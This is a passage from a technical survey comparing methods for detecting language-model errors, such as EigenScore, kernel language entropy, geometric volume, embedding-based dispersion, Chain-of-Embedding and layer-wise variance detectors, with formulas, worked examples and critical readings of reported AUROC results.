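The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix inside the determinant. The formula is justified by the entropy of a Gaussian distribution, which is half the log-determinant of its covariance plus a constant. The term α, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.001, keeps the logarithm finite when some eigenvalues are zero. Later papers associate EigenScore with other formulas. Nguyen and colleagues define it as the average squared distance from the mean, while Hoche and colleagues cite it for the spectral entropy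 and use the last layer. Results for "EigenScore" in one paper may therefore be weak evidence about the original score.

Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the NLI model and changes the aggregator. It uses the probability of entailment between two answers as the strength $W_{ij}$ of a link between them, so the answers form a network. In the variant with a heat kernel, the calculation is

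$$L = D - W, \qquad K = e^{-tL}, \qquad \mathrm{KLE} = -\mathrm{tr}(\bar K \log \bar K), \qquad \bar K = \frac{K}{\mathrm{tr}\,K}$$

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the total strength of each answer's links. The matrix K describes how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others after time t. Heat evens out quickly across strongly linked answers, which leaves one dominant eigenvalue and a low entropy. Separate groups keep their heat, so each group contributes a large eigenvalue. Graded links let the score treat two answers as related without treating them as equivalent.

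A further method measures the size of the region that the answers occupy. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, first reduce the number of coordinates. They then find k extreme points, called archetypes, such that every answer is approximately a weighted average of them. The archetypes $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ are the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle. With m = k − 1 and E the matrix whose columns are the edges $z_2 - z_1, \ldots, z_k - z_1$, geometric volume is

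$$H_G = \frac{1}{m} \log(V + \varepsilon), \qquad V = \frac{1}{m!} \sqrt{\det(E^\top E)}$$

The constant ε prevents a logarithm of zero. A distribution confined to a region of volume V has a differential entropy of at most log V, which only the uniform distribution reaches. The volume therefore limits how uncertain the model could be, provided that the simplex covers the answers. Phillips and colleagues also prove that a box built on the same edges, as in the earlier method Semantic Volume, has m! times the volume. With a fixed number of archetypes, this factor is the same for every question, so it cannot by itself change which questions rank as most uncertain.

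### The same split with near and far meanings

Suppose ten answers split six, three and one among three meanings. Their semantic entropy is 0.90 nats whatever the meanings are, but their dispersion depends on how similar the meanings' embeddings are. In the far case, the embeddings are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. In the near case, they are (0.77, 0.45, 0.45), (0.45, 0.77, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.77), and every pair has a similarity of 0.9. The table compares these cases with one in which all ten answers have the same embedding.

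| Score | All ten agree | 6–3–1, near | 6–3–1, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (discrete) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SEU | 0 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Radial dispersion | 0 | 3.42 | 10.80 |
| Spectral entropy | 0 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 2.05 | 2.82 |
| EigenScore | −2.60 | −2.13 | −1.97 |
| Area of the triangle of meanings | 0 | 0.087 | 0.866 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1.30 | 1.41 | 2.01 |

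The EigenScore row uses base-10 logarithms and leaves out the matrix J, which would distort vectors with only three coordinates. The last row uses cosine similarities as link strengths and sets t to 0.3.

SEU is easy to check by hand. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 18 share a meaning and 27 do not, so SEU is 27/45 × (1 − the similarity between different meanings). The answers are ten times as dispersed in the far case as in the near case. Spectral entropy equals semantic entropy in the far case because the nonzero eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1, the sizes of the groups. Spectral entropy would equal discrete semantic entropy if an encoder gave equivalent answers the same vector and different meanings perpendicular vectors.

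EigenScore behaves differently from the other scores. It rises by 0.47 from full agreement to the near case, but only by another 0.16 from the near case to the far case. Each empty direction contributes log α to the sum, so the score rises sharply when the answers spread in a new direction, even if they move only slightly. The area of the triangle ignores the group sizes, so a split of eight, one and one would have the same area, although its semantic entropy is only 0.64.

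Whether the distance between answers should matter depends on the question. If the answers are "in the small intestine", "in the intestines" and "in the gut", the model is hardly uncertain, and a low dispersion reflects this better than an entropy of 0.90. If the answers are three neighbouring years for the same event, at most one can be right, so a low dispersion understates the uncertainty.

Dispersion can also reflect differences in wording, as two examples from Chen and colleagues show. Asked when Mass in Latin ended, LLaMA-7B answered 1969 nine times, in wordings from "1969" to a full sentence, and 1965 once. Asked who said "have you no sense of decency", it named Joseph Welch five times, Joseph McCarthy four times and Stalin once. When the answers are grouped by meaning, the first set has an entropy of 0.33 and the second 0.94. EigenScore reverses this order, giving the first set −1.59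 and the second −1.85. At its threshold of −1.74, it still correctly classified the 1969 answer as wrong (the reference was "from 1967 onwards") and the Welch answer as right.

The examples also show that dispersion, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. When asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups, the model named the Detroit Red Wings every time, although the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore was −2.63, the same as for a question that the model answered correctly every time. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such overconfidence by capping the most extreme values in the hidden states during generation. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 across two models and two datasets.

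### Clustering embeddings before taking the entropy

Embeddings can also replace the NLI model while leaving the entropy formula unchanged. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) embed each answer together with its question, using the SimCSE encoder. They then apply K-medoids clustering, which chooses K of the answers as centres and assigns each remaining answer to the nearest centre. The algorithm tries different values of K and rejects any clustering in which the average distance from a centre exceeds a threshold τ. Among the rest, it compares the spread within clusters with the distance between them, and stops adding clusters when the improvement becomes small. The final score is the entropy of the cluster probabilities.

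One advantage of this method is that a person can inspect the clusters. Each has a real answer at its centre, and the distances show how tightly the other answers fit. But the algorithm forms at least two clusters unless all the embeddings are practically identical, so ten differently worded versions of one correct answer would have a positive entropy. Entailment clustering can avoid this. Raveendran and colleagues limit the problem by asking for answers "as briefly as possible" and by removing articles and capital letters before embedding them.

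The comparison covered Falcon-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B on five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions, SVAMP (arithmetic problems) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). With ten answers per question, embedding clusters had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 15 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. Their average advantage over semantic entropy was 0.005 (0.791 against 0.786), which is smaller than the reported errors of 0.02 to 0.04 on individual results. On SVAMP, embedding clusters did slightly worse on average, at 0.820 against 0.827.

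Raveendran and colleagues also tuned the embedding method but not semantic entropy. For each model and dataset, they chose the values of τ and a second threshold that gave the highest AUROC in cross-validation. This tuning requires questions with known answers, and it could account for a difference of 0.005. The fairest conclusion is that the two ways of grouping did equally well.

### How accurately dispersion detects errors

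Tests of these methods mainly measure detection accuracy, so they provide little evidence about fidelity. The table compares the average AUROC of several scores with that of semantic entropy on the same answers. Rows from different papers are not comparable because the papers use different models, questions and grading rules.

| Score | Tested by | Combinations of model and dataset | AUROC | Semantic entropy |
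|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Wang and colleagues | 12 | 0.765 | 0.761 |
| EigenScore, original formula | Wang and colleagues | 12 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| Squared distance from the mean (equivalent to SEU) | Nguyen and colleagues | 16 | 0.776 | 0.697 |
| Radial dispersion | Nguyen and colleagues | 16 | 0.789 | 0.697 |
| Radial dispersion, weighted | Nguyen and colleagues | 16 | 0.797 | 0.697 |
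| Geometric volume | Phillips and colleagues | 16 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Embedding clusters | Raveendran and colleagues | 20 | 0.791 | 0.786 |

The aggregators perform similarly, although their formulas look quite different. Effective rank scores 0.003 higher than EigenScore, and radial dispersion scores 0.013 higher than the squared distance. With ordinary Euclidean distance, radial dispersion scores 0.782, so using the ℓ1 distance instead adds only 0.007.

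Radial dispersion's large advantage over semantic entropy comes from one set of experiments, in which Nguyen and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on two science datasets and two sets of arithmetic problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.53, which is close to chance, while radial dispersion scored between 0.63 and 0.68. This may be because nearly every sampled answer to a hard question counts as a separate meaning, so semantic entropy reaches its maximum and can no longer rank the questions, while embedding distances still vary. The experiments do not test this explanation directly. On the SVAMP arithmetic problems, the share of answers that disagree with the majority scored between 0.85 and 0.94, roughly as well as radial dispersion, and computing it requires neither an encoder nor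 an NLI model.

Chen and colleagues reported larger gains for EigenScore in 2024, but mostly over weaker baselines. With LLaMA-7B, it scored 0.804 on CoQA, compared with 0.748 for the average word overlap between answers. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, it scored 0.827, slightly below perplexity at 0.836. Chen and colleagues copied their semantic entropy results from another paper, and when Wang and colleagues later ran both EigenScore and semantic entropy on the same answers, the difference almost disappeared. In Chen and colleagues' test on NQ, accuracy rose with the number of answers up to about 15, so using a dispersion score doesn't obviously reduce the number of samples needed.

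Grewal and colleagues compared the kinds of mistake that SEU and semantic entropy make. They drew five answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B, and set the threshold for each score that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On an open version of NQ with the Llama model, SEU accepted 78% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 65% and 17%. The difference between the two rates was 0.52 for SEU and 0.49 for semantic entropy with Llama, 0.54 and 0.49 with Phi, and 0.41 and 0.33 with Mistral. SEU was better overall by this measure, but a user who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers might still prefer semantic entropy at these thresholds.

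Geometric volume gave mixed results. Phillips and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, school science and two medical datasets, and it beat semantic entropy in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-4o mini on K-QA, which contains real patients' questions with long answers, it scored 0.677 and semantic entropy scored 0.505. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher, at 0.842 against 0.821. On a fifth dataset, they used geometric volume to recognise ambiguous prompts rather than wrong answers. It was only moderately successful, with AUROCs of 0.549 to 0.617.

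Unlike semantic entropy, embeddings can also be used to score individual answers. Phillips and colleagues rank each answer by its distance from its nearest neighbours, its distance from the mean and its reliance on archetypes that few other answers use. They then replace the model's default answer with the least unusual one. On questions where the sample contained both right and wrong answers, this reduced GPT-4o mini's rate of wrong answers by 6.9 percentage points on TriviaQA and 15.3 on K-QA. A simpler score based on similarity to the other answers reduced it by 7.7 and 15.1 points. Neither method helped Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, because when its default answer was wrong, very few of the sampled answers were right.

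### Contradictions that look similar

Every score above assumes that distance between embeddings corresponds to difference in meaning. Grewal and colleagues supported this assumption with pairs of sentences that an NLI model failed to recognise as equivalent. One pair, "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body", had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and two others scored 0.89 and 0.93. For the assumption to hold, contradictory answers must also have lower similarity than equivalent ones.

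Hoche and colleagues tested both requirements with answers to questions from NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without supporting passages. To make contradictory pairs, they had a language model replace the key fact in a correct answer while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, it changed the author in "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859" to Alfred Wallace. They also paired right and wrong sampled answers that ended with the same four words. For equivalent pairs, they matched the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest, and full-sentence answers with the bare names or phrases that the dataset gives as references.

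The second test produced 491 pairs, and each of the others produced 1,000. The last column of the table gives the average similarity from an encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained for the purpose.

| Pair | True relation | Existing operator | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, key fact changed | Contradictory | External encoder: 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Different facts, same last four words | Contradictory | Last-layer hidden state: 0.87 | 0.35 |
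| Shortest and longest correct answers | Equivalent | NLI model: 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference | Equivalent | NLI model: 0.27; external encoder: 0.36 | 0.57 |

Entailment probabilities and cosines have different scales, so the important comparison is between rows for the same operator. The external encoder gave contradictory sentences an average similarity of 0.91, but equivalent answers in different forms averaged only 0.36. For these pairs, similarity depended much more on the form of the answers than on the facts they stated.

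Wording can have a large effect on a dispersion score. Suppose ten answers split six, three and one among contradictory facts but share the same sentence structure, and answers that state different facts have a similarity of 0.91. SEU is then 0.05. If all ten answers instead give Paris, five in a full sentence and five in one word, with a similarity of 0.36 between the two forms, SEU is 0.36. That is about seven times as high, even though the answers all agree.

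These pairs are deliberately difficult, and ordinary samples contain easier ones. When a prompt asks for brief answers, most of them have the same form, so the remaining differences are more likely to be factual. That probably helps explain why SEU works in practice. The thresholds in Raveendran and colleagues' clustering also fit the diagnosis, since clusters evidently had to be very tight to keep different answers apart. The selected values of τ ranged from 0.10 to 0.25, distances that correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.995 to 0.97.

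The high similarity of contradictory answers also weakens the argument for radial dispersion, which has a theoretical advantage when groups of answers point in opposite directions and so have negative similarities. If contradictory answers usually have similarities near 0.9, such cases should be rare. The result for hidden states is less general because it concerns the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Hoche and colleagues did not test a middle layer, which EigenScore and effective rank normally use.

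Entailment scored low in this test, although Kuhn and colleagues found over 90% agreement between their NLI model and hand labels. They checked ordinary short answers, while this test paired the shortest correct answers with the longest. "Charles Darwin" does not entail that he published the book in 1859, so an NLI model can correctly find that entailment fails in one direction. Under strict entailment, the two answers then count as different, even though the extra detail is irrelevant to the question.

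### Training an encoder to compare answers

The trained encoder starts from the same external encoder, sentence-t5-large, but reads the question together with each answer. Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 3,160 questions in NQ-Open, and a larger language model marked them right or wrong against the reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example consists of a right answer a, another right answer b and a wrong answer c to the same question. With φ for the embedding, training minimises

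$$\max\big(0,\; \varphi_a \cdot \varphi_c - \varphi_a \cdot \varphi_b + 0.2\big)$$

The loss is zero when the similarity between the two right answers exceeds the similarity between the right and wrong answers by at least 0.2. The method assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing, which is true for questions with a single factual answer but not for questions with several.

Hoche and colleagues put the trained encoder into existing methods without changing their aggregators. They drew twenty answers per question from three text models and three vision-language models, and tested each model on three datasets. The encoder had not been trained on data from any of these models or datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

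| Aggregator | Usual operator | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy, Matérn kernel | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Spectral entropy, external embeddings | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Token entropy, one answer | 0.640 | 0.678 |

The score for a seventh method, spectral entropy with hidden states, rose from about 0.64 to 0.759. Across the seven methods and 18 combinations, the trained encoder improved 120 of 126 results. Token entropy differs from the other methods because it averages the uncertainty of the next-token probabilities over a single answer. For this method, the encoder only gives more weight to tokens that bear on the fact in question. This weighting made results worse for all three text models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining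 several facts.

The comparison step evidently matters more than the aggregator. Replacing the comparison operator raised the AUROC of the sampled methods by 0.07 to 0.12, while aggregators using the same encoder differ by at most 0.035. Even that difference depends partly on the similarity cut-off for grouping answers. Hoche and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, which gave discrete semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.724. With a cut-off of 0.7, it reached 0.751, nearly as high as spectral entropy.

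The choice of wrong answers in training strongly affected the score. With spectral entropy as the aggregator, the untrained encoder scored 0.679. Training it only to bring right answers together lowered the score to 0.650, and adding answers to unrelated questions as contrasts raised it to 0.705. With wrong answers to the same question as contrasts, the score reached 0.759. These answers share the right answer's topic and much of its wording, so the encoder has to rely on the fact that differs. Removing the question from the input lowered the score by only 0.017.

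The improvement over semantic entropy is probably larger in these experiments than it would be elsewhere. Semantic entropy scored only 0.577 on TriviaQA, compared with about 0.78 in Raveendran and colleagues' tests and 0.804 in *Semantic Self-Distillation*. Hoche and colleagues placed no limit on the length or form of answers, which creates the kind of variation that leads an NLI model to make errors. A system that prompts for short answers would gain less. Even so, semantic entropy with the trained encoder scored 0.840 on TriviaQA, higher than all three earlier figures.

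The performance of kernel language entropy depends on the form of the answers in the same way. With its usual NLI model, it scored about 0.07 higher than semantic entropy in experiments by Hoche and colleagues. Its heat-kernel version scored 0.02 lower than semantic entropy when Raveendran and colleagues asked for brief answers. Graded links between answers may help mainly when strict grouping separates many equivalent answers.

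The vision-language models answered questions about images from three datasets: AdVQA, OK-VQA and VizWiz. The encoder read the question and the answers but not the image. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, spectral entropy with the trained encoder scored 0.731, while the best unmodified method, kernel language entropy with the Matérn kernel, scored 0.699. For the text models, the scores were 0.786 and 0.682, an advantage about three times as large. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, on semantic Gaussian processes (2025), also covered vision-language models but focused on how to combine the comparisons.

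The encoder is trained with right and wrong labels, and its examples of agreement never pair two wrong answers, so it could learn which answers sound true as well as which ones agree. Hoche and colleagues report a similarity of 0.98 between two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France, practically the same as between two sentences naming Paris. That is the desired result, but it comes from one question and two simple changes of word order. If the encoder generally pushed wrong answers apart, the score would overstate the uncertainty of a language model that repeats an error. That would help detect errors, but the score would no longer measure how much the model's answers vary.

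## Measuring drift across layers and tokens in one generation

Dispersion scores avoid entailment checks but still need several answers. Another group of methods needs only the answer the user sees, because software can record the hidden states behind it without generating more text. Some of these methods compare the states of neighbouring layers, or of each layer and the last. Others compare the states of neighbouring tokens or of neighbouring steps in an argument.

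They also differ in whether they need labels, which are answers already marked right or wrong. A fixed formula that needs no labels can run on a new model or task immediately. A detector trained on labels is usually more accurate on data like its training data, but it can fail badly on other data.

### Chain-of-Embedding step by step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, treat the layers of a model as points along a path. Their method needs no labels. For an answer of T tokens, it averages the hidden states at each layer, from the input embeddings (layer 0) to the last layer L:

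$$\bar h^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

It then measures how far the average state moves from one layer to the next, and through what angle it turns:

$$M_\ell = \| \bar h^{(\ell+1)} - \bar h^{(\ell)} \|, \qquad A_\ell = \arccos \frac{\bar h^{(\ell+1)} \cdot \bar h^{(\ell)}}{\|\bar h^{(\ell+1)}\| \, \|\bar h^{(\ell)}\|}$$

Let $M_{0L}$ and $A_{0L}$ be the distance and angle between the first state and the last. The simpler of the two scores, CoE-R, divides each step by these totals and subtracts the turn from the distance:

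$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \left( \frac{M_\ell}{M_{0L}} - \frac{A_\ell}{A_{0L}} \right)$$

A higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. The signs in the formula are based on measurements of Qwen2-7B on four datasets, where right answers had longer paths than wrong ones, with less turning. Wang and colleagues compare the longer path to slow, deliberate human thought.

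The other score, CoE-C, limits the effect of a single abnormally large step. It treats each step as a complex number with length $M_\ell$ and angle $A_\ell$, averages these numbers, and takes the length of the result:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L} \left| \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} M_\ell \, e^{iA_\ell} \right|$$

Suppose a model has two steps, starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 1). The scores then depend only on the middle state.

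| Path | Middle state | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Wide detour | (2, 2) | 1.08 | 2.24 |
| Turning away first | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.19 | 0.87 |

The wide detour has the highest value on both scores, but the scores order the other two paths differently. One reason is that CoE-C depends only on the differences between the turning angles. Adding ten degrees to every turn would not change CoE-C, even though a larger average angle was one of the two signs of a wrong answer. CoE-C also leaves out the division by $M_{0L}$, so doubling every hidden state doubles the score. A threshold chosen for one model therefore has no meaning for another.

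### The 2024 results and a later test

Wang and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on six datasets in four domains. The table gives the average AUROC over the models, with token entropy and EigenScore for comparison.

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Token entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 | 0.479 |
| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 | 0.519 |
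| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.549 | 0.525 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.593 |

Given the hidden states, computing the score took about a millisecond, while generating an answer to a GSM8K problem took 12.6 seconds. The ten baselines did not include semantic entropy, so the results do not show whether the method could replace it. For Qwen1.5-7B in mathematics, CoE-R scored 0.384, so wrong answers tended to receive higher scores than right ones. This suggests that the signs in the formula might not be universal. CoE-C scored 0.772 on the same answers.

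Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, later tested both scores on twelve datasets and included semantic entropy. These are the average AUROCs for two of their models:

| Model | CoE-R | CoE-C | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.542 | 0.613 | 0.676 | 0.689 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.472 | 0.572 | 0.670 | 0.692 |

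Here Chain-of-Embedding did worse than token entropy, which also takes almost no computation. On SciQ, a set of science questions, CoE-R scored 0.654 with the smaller Llama model and 0.323 with the larger one, so the relation between path and correctness reversed within one family of models.

The kind of answer may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. Wang and colleagues had the models reason step by step, while many questions in the later test call for short answers. On MATH, which needs longer solutions, CoE-C with the 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched token entropy, at 0.709 against 0.712. Srey and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on labels, using the path's average distance and angle as inputs, and the AUROC rose consistently. The path therefore does contain information about correctness, but a formula with fixed signs can get the direction of that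 relationship wrong.

### Convergence towards the final layer

Comparing each layer with the last one avoids a choice between long and short paths. *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Bu, Zou and colleagues, starts from the logit lens, which applies the output matrix W to earlier hidden states to see which token scores highest at each layer. They found that well-known names and common phrases often settle at earlier layers, while less certain tokens emerge only at deeper ones.

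They first measured the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, but the curves for individual tokens were too irregular to use. They therefore measure the cosine similarity between the states themselves:

$$s_t^{(\ell)} = \cos\big(h_t^{(\ell)}, h_t^{(L)}\big)$$

For each token, the method smooths this curve and finds the layer τ, no earlier than layer 10, where it bends most sharply. It then computes two numbers. The semantic stability score is one minus the variance of the similarities up to τ. The convergence confidence score is the average slope after τ. Since the last layer always has a similarity of 1 with itself, the slope simplifies to

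$$\mathrm{CCS}_t = \frac{1 - s_t^{(\tau)}}{L - \tau}$$

A token that has nearly converged at the bend therefore counts as less confident than one that is still far from converging, which fits poorly with the observation that confident tokens settle early. For example, in a model with 32 layers and a bend at layer 20, a token with a similarity of 0.4 at the bend scores 0.050, while a token with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.017.

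The method averages the two numbers for each token, then sums the averages over the answer, weighted by attention. The weights come from the attention head in the last layer that spreads its attention most evenly over a set of example texts. Choosing this head requires examples from the task but no labels.

Bu and colleagues tested the new score with six Qwen and Llama models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.708 over the 24 combinations, compared with 0.660 for semantic entropy, and was higher in every combination. It also did better in mathematics. With the largest Llama model on GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.603 for semantic entropy.

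The ablation results make this advantage hard to interpret. Averaged over the same 24 combinations, the stability score alone had an AUROC of 0.527 and the convergence score alone 0.555. With Qwen-7B on CoQA, they scored 0.511 and 0.474, both about chance, but combining them gave 0.767. Replacing the attention weights with a plain average over tokens still gave 0.745. Two scores near chance can combine into a good one if their errors cancel, but Bu and colleagues do not show that this happens. An independent replication would be more useful here than a test on another dataset.

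The same experiments include a rare test of whether the score reproduces semantic entropy. The Pearson correlation between the two, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, ranged from 0.014 to 0.135, so the score does not reproduce semantic entropy. Bu and colleagues conclude that the two capture different aspects of uncertainty and could complement each other.

The correlations are lower than expected from the AUROCs. Two scores that both detect errors should be correlated, because both tend to differ between right and wrong answers. With Qwen-7B on Natural Questions (NQ), the AUROCs were 0.784 and 0.756. If half the answers were wrong and the scores followed bell curves and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation would be about 0.2 in magnitude. Bu and colleagues found 0.033. The sign is also unexpected. Their score rises with confidence, so the correlation should be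 negative, but all 24 values are positive. They may have reversed the score's sign before computing the correlations.

### Variance across layers with a learned detector

Srey and colleagues attribute the failures of Chain-of-Embedding to its strict assumption about how hidden states evolve. Their method, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), assumes only that uncertainty affects how widely a token's states spread across the layers. It learns from labeled examples which patterns of spread accompany errors.

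For each token t, SIVR computes three numbers:

$$v_t = \log\det(\Sigma_t + \alpha I), \qquad c_t = 1 - \Big\| \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \frac{h_t^{(\ell)}}{\|h_t^{(\ell)}\|} \Big\|, \qquad e_t = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The generalised variance $v_t$ uses the covariance $\Sigma_t$ of the token's states over all layers and a small constant α. The circular variance $c_t$ measures how much the states differ in direction. The third number is the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

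The first two measure dispersion across layers instead of sampled answers. Generalised variance resembles EigenScore, while circular variance, like SEU, depends only on the average cosine similarity between pairs. Both therefore compare all pairs of layers, not just neighbouring ones as Chain-of-Embedding does.

A small transformer takes these numbers as input token by token, along with a compressed version of the hidden states, and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. Keeping the tokens in order preserves local signals that an average would hide. For example, in a false statement placing the city of Praia in Portugal, the generalised variance settled and then rose sharply at the word "Portugal".

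Over three models and twelve datasets, SIVR had an average AUROC of 0.795. The best competing method, which also needs labels, reached 0.764, and semantic entropy reached 0.686. An ablation with Ministral-8B shows where the accuracy comes from:

| Input to the trained detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generalised and circular variance | 0.713 |
| Both variances and token entropy | 0.763 |
| Hidden states only | 0.755 |
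| Both variances, token entropy and compressed hidden states | 0.781 |

Three numbers per token worked slightly better than the thousands in the full hidden states. But adding token entropy raised the AUROC by 0.05, so the spread across layers misses some of the information in the output distribution, even with labels used to interpret it.

The trained detector also performs worse on datasets it was not trained on. When Srey and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on others, again with Ministral-8B, the average AUROC fell to 0.606 with the three numbers, 0.587 with the complete method and 0.494 with hidden states only. Srey and colleagues emphasise that the three numbers transferred best, but token entropy, which needs no training, averages 0.644 on the same seven test sets. A user with labels only from a different task would therefore have done better with token entropy, at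 least for this model.

### A path through another model

Commercial services rarely expose hidden states. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, therefore pass the question and the finished answer through BERT, a small, older language model that reads text but is not built to write it. Their method, Structural Confidence, follows BERT's last-layer states from token to token and describes the path with 70 numbers:

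- 48 measure smoothness, using the slow frequencies of the path and the eigenvalues of a network that links similar tokens.
- Six measure local movement, including the total length of the path and the variance of its steps $\|h_t - h_{t-1}\|$.
- 16 form a histogram of the distances between all pairs of tokens.

A set of decision trees, trained on labelled answers, turns these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct. The trees can also use an embedding of the whole text.

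Yang and colleagues argue that a model's hidden states change smoothly when it is confident and erratically when it is uncertain. BERT's states cannot show this directly, because they depend only on the text. If a confident model and an uncertain one gave the same answer in the same words, both answers would get the same score. The method is therefore more like a classifier of suspicious text than a measure of the answering model's uncertainty.

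They tested it on answers from GPT-4o to questions based on FEVER (general claims), SciFact (scientific claims) and WikiBio (biographies), with the following AUROCs:

| Input to the decision trees | FEVER | SciFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.573 | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| Text embedding only | 0.682 | 0.255 | 0.683 |
| Both | 0.683 | 0.335 | 0.686 |

The path alone is close to chance, and it adds at most 0.003 to the text embedding's AUROC on FEVER and WikiBio. On SciFact, all three versions do worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.460 offers little of the protection that Yang and colleagues expect from the path when embeddings fail. Their "semantic entropy" baseline used a single answer, so it cannot stand in for semantic entropy computed from several sampled answers.

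### Transport cost between reasoning steps

A user may want to know where the reasoning in a long solution first went wrong. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, average the last-layer states within each reasoning step and look for an unusual transition between steps. They project the averages onto a few directions that separate first errors from correct steps. For each step, they combine the projected position $z_t$, its change since the previous step, and the change in that change into one vector $\varphi_t$.

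The score is the cost of transporting this vector to the cloud of vectors from correct steps. Optimal transport normally has to match two distributions, but here one of them is a single point, which leaves only one possible match. With ordinary squared distance as the cost, the result is

$$S(t) = \mathbb{E}\,\| \varphi_t - Y \|^2 = \| \varphi_t - \mu \|^2 + \text{constant}$$

where Y is a random vector from the cloud and μ is the cloud's mean. Transport cost therefore ranks steps by their distance from the average correct transition. The detectors do not threshold this cost directly. Alvarez and Baheri train two of them, and both need labels for individual steps.

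The teacher is a small network that uses summaries of position and movement. Before computing them, it centres each solution on the average of its correct steps, so it needs correctness labels for the steps of the solution it is judging. It therefore can't be deployed, and Alvarez and Baheri present it only as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states. The student is a recurrent network that learns from the labels and the teacher's outputs. Once trained, it needs only the hidden states of a finished solution.

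The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps. For comparison, it includes a linear probe and an earlier detector, LLM-Check, which Alvarez and Baheri ran in an attention-based version.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.910 | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| Student | 0.750 | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
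| LLM-Check (attention) | 0.619 | 0.480 | 0.557 | 0.698 |
| Token entropy | 0.571 | 0.545 | 0.508 | 0.644 |

Methods that detected errors well did not always locate them well. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematical problems, using the student found the exact first error in 34.4% of cases, while using token entropy found it in 46.3%.

The student did not transfer to other models. Its AUROC was about 0.94 when Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested it on the same model, but fell to between 0.334 and 0.585 when they trained it on one of Qwen, Llama and Mistral and tested it on another. This is unsurprising, because the student's inputs are raw coordinates, which need not match between models. The AUROC also fell sharply, to between 0.513 and 0.625, when they tested the student on a dataset left out of training.

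The teacher scored between 0.901 and 0.917 across the three models. Alvarez and Baheri conclude that the geometric signal is stable and that the difficulty is recovering it without labels. But the centring gives the teacher an advantage unrelated to reasoning, because only correct steps contribute to the average, and each one pulls the average towards itself.

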